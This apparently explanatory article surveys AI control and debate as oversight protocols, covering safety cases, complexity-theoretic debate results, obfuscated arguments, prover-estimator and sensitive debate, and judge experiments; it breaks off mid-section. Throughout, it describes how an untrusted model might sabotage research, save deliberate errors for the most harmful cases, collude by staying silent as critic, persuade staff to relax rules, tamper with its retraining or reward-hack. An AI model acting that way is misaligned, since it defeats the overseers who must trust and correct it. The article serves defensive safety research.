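# Using debate and other oversight protocols to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy

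## What are debate and AI control, and why combine them?

AI control is the part of AI safety that aims to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if it tries to. Debate is a method for judging the work of AI systems more capable than their overseers. Two such systems argue against each other, and a less capable judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which wins. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a method of AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems whose aims match those of the people who develop and use them. Control is designed for the possibility that alignment has failed. A developer might still want to use debate and control together, because many safeguards depend on someone being able to tell harmful work from good work, and debate is a proposed way to do that.

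Suppose an AI company wants its strongest model to do research that would take a skilled person a week or two. The staff can read the result but cannot redo the work, and they may miss subtle faults in the analysis. They also cannot verify what the model is aiming at. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the worrying case in which a model confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. They expect supervision to become harder as the gap between model and overseer widens, so for sufficiently powerful systems they plan to use AI as well as people for oversight.

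### Arguing that a model is safe

Before using such a model, the company could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Several older industries already use safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapt the practice to advanced AI. In their version, the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a period of use is below an acceptable threshold (their example is 0.1%).

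They distinguish four kinds of argument. A developer may argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any setting or, much later, may defer to AI advisers that have earned credibility. Control and trustworthiness arguments apply in between, when the model is capable enough to be dangerous and nobody has yet shown that it is credible.

In a control argument, the developer assumes that the untrusted model will pursue its best available strategy for causing harm, and argues that the safeguards would still work. A red team, which attacks the system on the developer's behalf, lists the strategies open to the model and tests whether the model could carry them out with the safeguards in place. The red team also has to show that it is roughly as good as the model at thinking of strategies. A control argument doesn't depend on the model's motives, whereas a trustworthiness argument mostly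 does. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could cause harm but argues that it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. A control argument fails if the model is more capable than the tests revealed, while a trustworthiness argument fails if the model behaved well in the tests for reasons that do not last.

Clymer and colleagues rate control arguments as fairly practical and potentially strong, but they see two ways more capable models could defeat them. A superhuman model might devise plans that the red team never considered. Monitoring will also become difficult once models perform "work that humans can't cheaply evaluate". Debate is mainly relevant to the second problem, because cutting a model off from the internet and limiting its permissions doesn't help a company tell a sound research paper from a sabotaged one.

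### The debate game

Debate is an oversight protocol, a set of fixed rules by which a weaker overseer, with AI help, judges the work of a stronger model. Researchers call the wider problem of overseeing stronger models scalable oversight. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading protocol of this kind and proposes an alternative that borrows from mediation and has the models work through their disagreement together.

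*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the original debate game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

For example, suppose one model writes a long program to remove duplicate entries from a customer list and claims that the program is correct. The judge cannot tell whether it is by reading it. The opposing model says the program deletes a real customer whenever two people share a name and a date of birth, and supplies two such records. The first model replies that an earlier step compares customer numbers, and points to the line. The judge now has to examine only one line and two records, which is much less work than examining the whole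 program.

The judge in this example only had to assess the alleged flaw, not find it. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, prefer debate to direct human supervision partly because people can often evaluate a criticism they could not have produced. Irving and colleagues order tasks by difficulty in a similar way. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result. On harder tasks, a person would miss an answer's flaws without help. On still harder ones, the alleged flaws are themselves hard to judge, and so on. Debate is meant to handle the whole series. In recursive versions, the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until the judge rules on a single small claim.

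All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a dishonest debater always faces an opponent with the easier task, and training both sides to win should push both towards honesty. The 2018 paper offers some evidence for the claim but treats whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. It could well be false in some settings. For example, a long argument may contain an error that neither debater can feasibly find, so the honest debater can't refute it.

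In the 2018 game the two debaters have the same role. Many later experiments use an unequal version, in which one model proposes an answer and a critic assesses or attacks it. To test whether opposition helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with both consultancy and a judge who answers alone. The lone judge provides a baseline, but consultancy is more informative about the effect of opposition, because even an unopposed expert argument may teach the judge something.

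How consultancy is set up affects how it compares with debate. In several experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in those experiments do worse with a consultant than with a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) objects that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. It uses open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it produced. Outperforming open consultancy is better evidence for debate, because a developer would not normally order a model to argue for something false.

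### Checking outputs and training models

A developer can use debate to check a model's outputs or to train the model. The study by Elasky and colleagues uses it for checking, without training any model on the results. A proposer solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge labels it correct or incorrect. A company could use such a label to decide whether to accept an answer, reject it or send it to a human expert.

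Training with debate relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each output and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) derive the reward from a judge's verdict. One model plays both generator and critic on mathematics problems, and a weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, judges each exchange by voting eight times. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Over many rounds, the model becomes better at winning in both roles. Whether it also becomes more truthful depends on the judge, because training also reinforces behaviour that wins through the judge's mistakes. Reward hacking occurs when a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal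 instead of doing the task well.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. They point out that after training, the model can answer the question without a debate.

When a model may be working against its developer, using debate to check its answers requires different assurances from using debate to train it. Checking is a safeguard outside the model, and it protects the developer only if the critic points out the problem in the particular answer that matters. A critic that is a copy of the suspect model may share its aims and say nothing. Training is meant to change the model itself, so the developer has to argue that the model really tried to win the debates during training and will keep behaving the same way afterwards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two uses by continuing both the debates and the training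 during deployment.

A control argument has to assume that the model may be adversarial, but not all oversight experiments do. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, debate and the mediation protocol are similarly vulnerable when a model is fundamentally dishonest or adversarial, and its experiments concern competent models instead. Such experiments may show that a judge gets better information from models that are trying to do the task, but they do not show that a safeguard would hold against a model trying to defeat it.

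### Three proposed benefits

The most familiar argument for debate is that it provides capability access, meaning useful work at or near the level the model can reach, under conditions the developer judges safe enough. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the 2018 debate proposal as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI systems. Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained debaters would be about as strong as models built with no safety measures, since developers would otherwise be tempted to use the unsafe models. In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at UK AISI proposes using honest systems to research the rest of the alignment problem without the risk that they sabotage the work.

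Debate succeeds if, at a fixed level of risk, it gets the developer better work than the same judge could obtain through consultancy or by working alone, and if the quality of that work comes close to a ceiling set by what the model can do. In mathematics, Kenton and colleagues can estimate this ceiling by training a model directly against the correct answers. Open-ended research has no answer key, so a developer would want debate there, but its success would be hard to measure. Better average accuracy is also not enough, because a model could do excellent work on nearly every task and sabotage the one that mattered.

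Debate might help a developer see when not to use a capability. A risk signal is evidence from the protocol that a capability cannot be used without exceeding the accepted level of risk. For example, debates might expose harmful work more often than the developer can tolerate, or show that the judge cannot reliably settle a certain class of question. A researcher at UK AISI describes a version of the second outcome in a public exchange about the debate safety case. The AI systems understand a better theory than their overseers do, and the debate cannot convey it, but it can show that the question lies outside the range where the overseers' theory is reliable. The researcher calls this a "capability cap" because the systems know something that people cannot use.

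A useful risk signal should appear when using the capability would be dangerous, be mostly absent otherwise, and arrive early enough to change a decision. If a protocol flagged every hard question, it would be cautious, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it. The signal should also let the developer distinguish a dangerous model from a poor judge or a badly designed debate, because each problem needs a different fix.

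The third proposed benefit is that debate might still help when the theory's assumptions do not hold. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments might together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. On this view, debate could lower the risk without guaranteeing safety. One UK AISI researcher expects a period in which control measures deal with threats such as a model persuading staff to relax the rules or tampering with its own retraining, while debate helps catch subtler sabotage of research.

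To demonstrate a partial safety gain, a developer would have to compare the same control arrangement with and without debate, in conditions where debate's guarantees have failed, and find that debate makes harmful actions rarer or harder to carry out. The safeguards also need to fail reasonably independently. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with a separate brake for each wheel, where one cable can snap without disaster. The analogy overstates the safety of any arrangement in which a single model could defeat several safeguards at once. If the arguments that fool the judge also fool the monitor, debate adds much less protection than the number of safeguards suggests.

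### Control, alignment or both

Shah and colleagues place these methods in two lines of defence. Better oversight, including debate, helps train an aligned model, and control limits the damage if that training fails. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch does not fit neatly into either line. A developer using it would argue that training has brought both debaters close to their best play, that a model playing this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases, and that continued training keeps this share below a stated error rate, written ε, during use. Finally, the developer would argue that a model with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in the setting where it works.

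In a footnote they call it debatable whether this is an example of control, alignment or both. It resembles control in that the argument does not guarantee that good behaviour will survive a change of circumstances, or that the model has internalised particular values. (The printed footnote omits the "not", but the passage needs it to make sense.) The argument also allows for some misaligned outputs. It resembles alignment in that it relies mainly on what happens in training, whereas a typical control argument relies on barriers around the finished model. They add that strong enough evidence that the model is not holding back in training might also make it possible to guarantee robustness, which would bring the case closer to the usual meaning of alignment.

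The forum version of the sketch, from UK AISI, makes the connection with control more explicit. The developer does not know where the judge will fail, so it assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, as if a highly competent schemer had chosen it. The same worry appears in UK AISI's research agenda. Standard learning theory treats failures as scattered at random across the cases a model meets, but a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to fail. An error rate of one in a thousand could then do much more harm than the same rate of random errors, because the model could save its errors for the most harmful cases.

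A limit on the average error rate is therefore not enough to make the safety case. Debate would provide that limit, but the developer would also have to use control measures to restrict the setting so tightly that errors at the permitted rate, even deliberate ones, could not add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to obtain robust evidence that a model is not holding back during debate training.

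## How can a weak judge check a stronger model through debate?

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch works only if debaters that play well also answer correctly, even on questions where the judge could never follow the whole argument. Theorists have looked for debate rules that would make this true. Their results depend heavily on what the debaters can work out and how much one small mistake can damage an argument.

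### One path through a tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters could have replied differently at each step, or discussed the beaches instead. The full case for either destination is a tree of claims and counterclaims too large to show to the judge, and the debate follows one path through it.

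The judge can learn about the rest of the tree from one path because the debaters choose that path. If the first debater had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, it would have raised that instead. So when Bali survives the best objection a strong opponent can find, the judge has some reason to think it would survive the others. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves in a game of Go can watch two professionals play and conclude that the winner is probably the better player. But if the opponent overlooks the passport problem or keeps quiet about it, the judge learns very little from the path.

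Debate has stricter rules than ordinary conversation. A debater that abandons Alaska and switches to Hawaii loses, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. The judge also shouldn't stop the debate as soon as they feel sure, since each new statement in this example could make a different answer look obvious.

Recursive debate applies the same idea to claims that the debaters can split into smaller ones. Suppose a model reports how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. It must also report how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half, the model splits that half again, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge has to do some addition and check whether one number is prime.

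### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how far this could go. They replaced the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If H answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one model may offer a piece of evidence x for H to check, H can settle the problems in NP, where the answer is yes exactly when some x makes H(q, x) true. An opponent adds a second condition: there must be an x such that H still accepts the claim whatever reply y the opponent gives. With many turns, the condition for "yes" becomes

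∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is a statement" and ∀ means "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The 2018 theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in debate gives the right answer. The prime-counting problem is one example, and perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is another.

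The judge does not need to read much of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and transcript the judge has to inspect. In their main technique, cross-examination, one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation and the other names one step that is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation with s elementary steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, so 23 bits are enough to settle a dispute over about a million steps. They also prove that if the judge inspects a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE.

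Both results assume that the debaters can compute anything. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half of the range the model has miscounted, and finding out could take an enormous amount of computation. No real model could play optimally on every problem in PSPACE, and Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy. The theorem shows that the judge's limits need not be what restricts debate, but it doesn't show that an honest model can do the computation needed to win.

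### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater, as well as the judge, to be efficient. It treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, while the judge can consult real people. In the simplest version, the first debater writes out its complete reasoning, the second points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

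If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, only slightly more than solving the problem without a debate. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. This proves that, in this setting, lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues hoped.

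People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol handles uncertain judgments. For example, a researcher asks a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If a second debater disputes this prediction, raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how strongly small errors in these predictions can affect the final answer. For some tasks K is a small constant. In the worst case it is proportional to T, and the method does not reduce the number of human judgments.

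This protocol has a serious drawback, because the first debater must write out an argument in which a person could check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up, considers a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. The model can apply the shortcut in a moment, but a full justification might be about as long as the training data.

Recursive debate may let a person judge a long argument without seeing all of it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that make sense to the model, and each unpacks into 1,000 steps that a person could check, for a million in total. The first debater writes out the 1,000 high-level steps, the second picks one, and the first unpacks only that one, so they write out about 2,000 steps instead of a million. This works only if the second debater knows which step to pick.

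### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know is flawed, but neither can feasibly locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they ran debates between people on physics questions (*Debate update*, 2020). They had already changed the rules to stop debaters from being evasive or exploiting ambiguous words, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

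Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater can show that the number is not prime by running a standard test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, which are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no smaller prime factors. It picks a value X and makes two subclaims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't tell which. If it could reliably tell, it could narrow the range repeatedly until it had factored the number. The dishonest debater can also keep splitting the range, and almost every interval the judge looks at will in fact contain no factor.

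Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to succeed, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They were more worried by a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues for "A" and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then splits both statements in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false.

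The judge can't reject every long argument in which a single error would be fatal, because honest arguments often have the same structure. In the physics debates, some honest arguments had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom to reach the right verdict. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, so checking a few steps is unlikely to distinguish it from an honest argument, in which every checked step is correct.

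An expert's real reasons may not help either. People (and presumably models) often know things through experience and pattern recognition, and the argument they would give a layperson has a different structure from the reasoning that convinced them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check. This is much less than the 2018 theorem seemed to allow. The limit is a serious problem for a developer with an untrusted model, because the human debaters in these experiments could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied.

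### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is designed so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave a plain summary of the first version, whose main theorem turned out to contain an error in the way it defined stability. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected the definition and changed the scoring. The corrected protocol has these steps:

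1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover gets a small opening reward if it matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims. A rule that everyone accepts determines the claim from the subclaims (for instance, the claim is true if most of them are).
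3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. It can also describe how they are related, for example by stating that exactly one of ten is false without saying which.
4. A trusted source of randomness draws a set of true-or-false answers from the estimator's probabilities, and the rule turns these answers into a verdict on the claim. The prover's score depends on whether the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover predicted.
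5. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim and the probability the estimator gave it.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw. The prover has to supply the evidence for the final claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the path that the debate took.

The score in each round is

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (v − p).

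Here p is the estimator's earlier probability, v is the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false), and a is the prover's prediction (+1 for "too low", −1 for "too high", 0 for "about right"). The round number k counts down from d to 0, and ρ is a constant greater than 1, fixed in advance, so the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. Suppose the estimator gave a claim 90%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover that predicted "too high" gains 0.3 times that round's stakes on average.

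#### Why a dishonest prover gains almost nothing

Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't gain on average. For example, an obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims that must all hold, where exactly one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing when they are compared. The prover then picks a subclaim and predicts that 90% is too low. If human judgment then decides whether that subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To do better, the prover would have to know which subclaim is false.

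The general proof extends this to any strategy that the prover might use. It begins with an estimator that considers every combination of answers equally likely. If some inexpensive test that makes use of the prover can distinguish these probabilities from the truth on average, the estimator's probabilities move a little in the direction that the test indicates. A standard result about this kind of step-by-step correction, called online gradient descent, limits how many corrections can be necessary. At the end, the prover can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, and the estimator is not enormously more expensive to run than the prover. The prover's average score is then at most

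Pr[the prover's answer is correct] / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. A prover that always lies gets at most η.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't provide a way to build one. Each correction relies on knowing the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure on a hard question. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good. The estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the prover can offer only a few at a time.

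#### Why an honest prover can win

Completeness means that an honest prover can win. It requires that the prover know the correct answer to every subclaim it raises and that the argument be stable. The honest prover always predicts the direction of the estimator's error correctly and pursues the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest from the truth. An estimator that lied about the main claim must then either return to the truth at some point, which makes its probabilities inconsistent from one round to the next, or keep lying until human judgment contradicts it.

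Because the stakes rise, a dishonest estimator eventually loses more than it gained earlier. With ρ = 4 and one round of subclaims, for example, an estimator that is completely wrong about the main claim deprives the prover of an opening reward of 1/16 but later loses at least 1/4. The estimator therefore does best by being honest, and the prover's average score is then at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

A prover that maximises its score therefore does better by telling the truth, as long as it has a suitable argument to offer. The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times in training for each update to the prover. They also point out that the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

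### Stability

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims do not change the conclusion. Suppose a claim has three independent pieces of evidence and stands if at least two of them are sound. If each is 90% likely to be sound, the claim is 97.2% likely to stand. Lowering each piece to 89% reduces this only to 96.6%. Suppose instead that an argument has twenty steps, all of which must hold. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion. If every step is independently 99% likely, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 82%. A dishonest estimator could therefore make a correct argument seem much weaker by taking one percentage point off each step, and each estimate would still look reasonable.

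In the formal definition, each subclaim may be wrong with probability at most e, and the errors may be correlated in whatever way does the most damage. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × e. For a majority of three true subclaims, ρ is 1.5. For twenty steps that must all hold, ρ is 20, because any failure is fatal and, in the worst case, no two steps fail together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

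In training, the developer has to run a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ before getting a useful signal, compared with qᵈ for simple recursive debate with q subclaims per round. If every subclaim has to hold, as is often the case in mathematical proofs, ρ equals q and the new protocol doesn't reduce the number of debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

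The soundness guarantee does not depend on stability. If the prover knows the right answer but has only a fragile argument for it, the protocol rejects the argument. The prover's average score then falls below a known threshold, so the overseer can at least tell that the debates haven't produced an answer to rely on.

How often stable arguments exist is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that they exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but the judge then needs a way to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, three studies that use the same faulty dataset amount to one piece of evidence, and an untrusted model would have an incentive to present them as three.

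### How much has changed since 2020?

Beth Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but argued that it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. A protocol can always avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She had always seen the problem as how to distinguish those arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile. In her view, the new protocol does not solve the examples that she and Christiano gave in 2020, and the paper's title was a little misleading.

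Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, was less ready to concede the point. He suggested that most people who know about obfuscated arguments should find the result significant, because they had not seen these arguments as a problem only for honest provers. Barnes answered that she had always seen them that way.

The disagreement is partly about which benefit matters, because the result is more encouraging for safety than for getting useful work out of the model. Under simple recursive debate, a dishonest model could win with an argument that nobody could refute. In theory, it no longer gains from doing this, which should matter to a developer who suspects that a model is working against them. But the developer gets no additional work out of the model on questions where all the honest arguments are fragile.

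Barnes described two ways the remaining problem might be solved. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. Or a better protocol might identify cases where the debaters would easily have found a flaw if there had been one. Experiments could test the first possibility, but Irving said that most of those conducted since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

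### Do both debaters need to know the same things?

In the same discussion, a reader asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator did not. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have similar abilities and access to the same heuristics, and summarised the requirement as "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B the estimator. In the proof, the estimator can use the prover's abilities at every step. In practice, the two would be copies of the same model, or very similar models, and the estimator would see the prover's context or reasoning. If the prover is a much stronger model, it may have arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

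This is a problem for control, because the models that a developer trusts are likely to be weaker than the one it is worried about. A copy of the untrusted model has the knowledge to expose the flaw but may not try to, and the theory simply assumes that each side plays to win.

### The 2026 instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a critic that has a simpler job. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favoring those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim.

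For example, a prover argues that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some method because 66 of them do. If the overall claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must not support it. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of catching a false statement. If the prover instead claims that only 50 papers support the method, a single error would reverse the majority. The critic can then show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and the prover loses. To win, the prover therefore has to offer a less sensitive argument.

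With d levels of subclaims, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 64 per debate, so about 300 debates are enough to catch a false answer with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking the entire bottom level instead would mean checking about 970,000 claims.

The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which apply to each question instead of an average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

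The critic also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. It only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to choose among them at random. The prover and critic therefore don't need to have such similar knowledge, and in principle a simple program that the developer trusts could act as the critic. The prover still has to know the answers to its own subclaims, and someone has to check that the subclaims settle the main claim.

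Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If each step of the best available argument has sensitivity at least ρ, any method that is wrong with probability at most δ must consult human judgment at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ times. With ρ = 4, d = 3 levels and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 58 consultations. The bound applies to each argument individually, which is why they call the protocol instance-optimal. It holds even if the critic is honest and can see the whole tree.

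The bound counts consultations by the critic and the judge together, including those in which the critic only predicts what a person would say, so it limits the total work of checking, not just human time. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same dispute with one real human judgment, but its debaters must first work through the entire tree.

The bound also assumes that human judgment is a black box. Some of the most powerful results about checking computations avoid this limit by using the internal details of the checking procedure. Li and colleagues doubt this can be done for human judgment, since it would be like reading the code of a person's mind. They leave open whether a better protocol could use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, or relax the black-box assumption in some other way.

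### Fallible judges and learnable strategies

All of these protocols rely on people judging the final claim well. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if people consistently underrated claims that sound negative. Irving's reply separated the question of whether the full argument would lead to a safe answer if people judged every step from the question of whether debate reaches the same answer with much less work. The theorems mostly address the second question, but a systematic bias can make even the full argument lead to an unsafe answer. Irving's example was AI systems doing safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

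The theorems also show that winning strategies exist, but a model may not learn them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to work it out from one verdict at a time, without ever seeing the correct answers. In some constructed cases, competing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, whereas cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

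In this model, the judge's errors can cause the learner to make disproportionately many mistakes. In ordinary online learning, a learner that receives k wrong labels eventually makes only slightly more than k mistakes. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant d greater than 1, there are debate problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge is wrong k times. These are worst cases, and real judges and questions may lead to fewer mistakes. But a low error rate for the judge doesn't by itself guarantee a low error rate for the model it trains.

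## Does debate help a weaker judge reach correct verdicts?

A company using debate can benefit from a model's capabilities only as far as the judge can tell good work from bad. Suppose the model writes 100 programs, of which 74 are correct. If nobody can pick out the 26 faulty ones, the company has to use all 100 or none. Approving faulty programs exposes the company to harm, and rejecting correct ones wastes the model's work.

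Researchers can study whether debate helps a weaker judge without training any model to debate. They take questions with known answers, have a strong model argue about them before a weaker judge, and count the judge's correct verdicts. Julian Michael explains the reasoning behind these tests, called sandwiching, in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If debate helps non-experts judge as well as experts, experts might be able to use it to supervise a model that surpasses any person.

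### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first clear successes came from reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, including competitive debaters from New York University, argued about short stories. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters had and could show verified quotations from it. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single consultant. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models replaced the human debaters, and judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. People were better judges than AI models in every protocol tested in that study.

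Khan and colleagues examined the human judges' 161 mistakes in 953 verdicts and found different causes in consultancy and debate. A judge who hears no contrary evidence from a consultant can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has read the story too and can quote it. Most wrong verdicts in debates came from the honest debater choosing quotations badly.

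Debate helps here partly because it gives the judge access to text they otherwise couldn't see. That would help a company whose model has read thousands of files that the staff haven't. But a highly capable model would also reason better than its overseers about material that everyone can see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, and in six of them the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate did better than consultancy on all nine, but on those six it had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

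Kenton and colleagues found more encouraging results when the strong model chose which answer to defend. As a consultant, the model convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge accepted slightly fewer of the model's right answers but rejected many more of its wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that AI judges had seen few debates in training and would improve with practice.

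UK AISI points out that both 2024 studies used protocols similar to the original debate game. Neither study tested the later versions with stronger theoretical guarantees, such as prover-estimator debate.

### Checking visible code and logic

Elasky and colleagues returned to the harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. In each of five debater-judge pairs, the debater was better at solving the problems than the judge. In one pair, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

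They measured the judge's verdicts with a score called macro-F1. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

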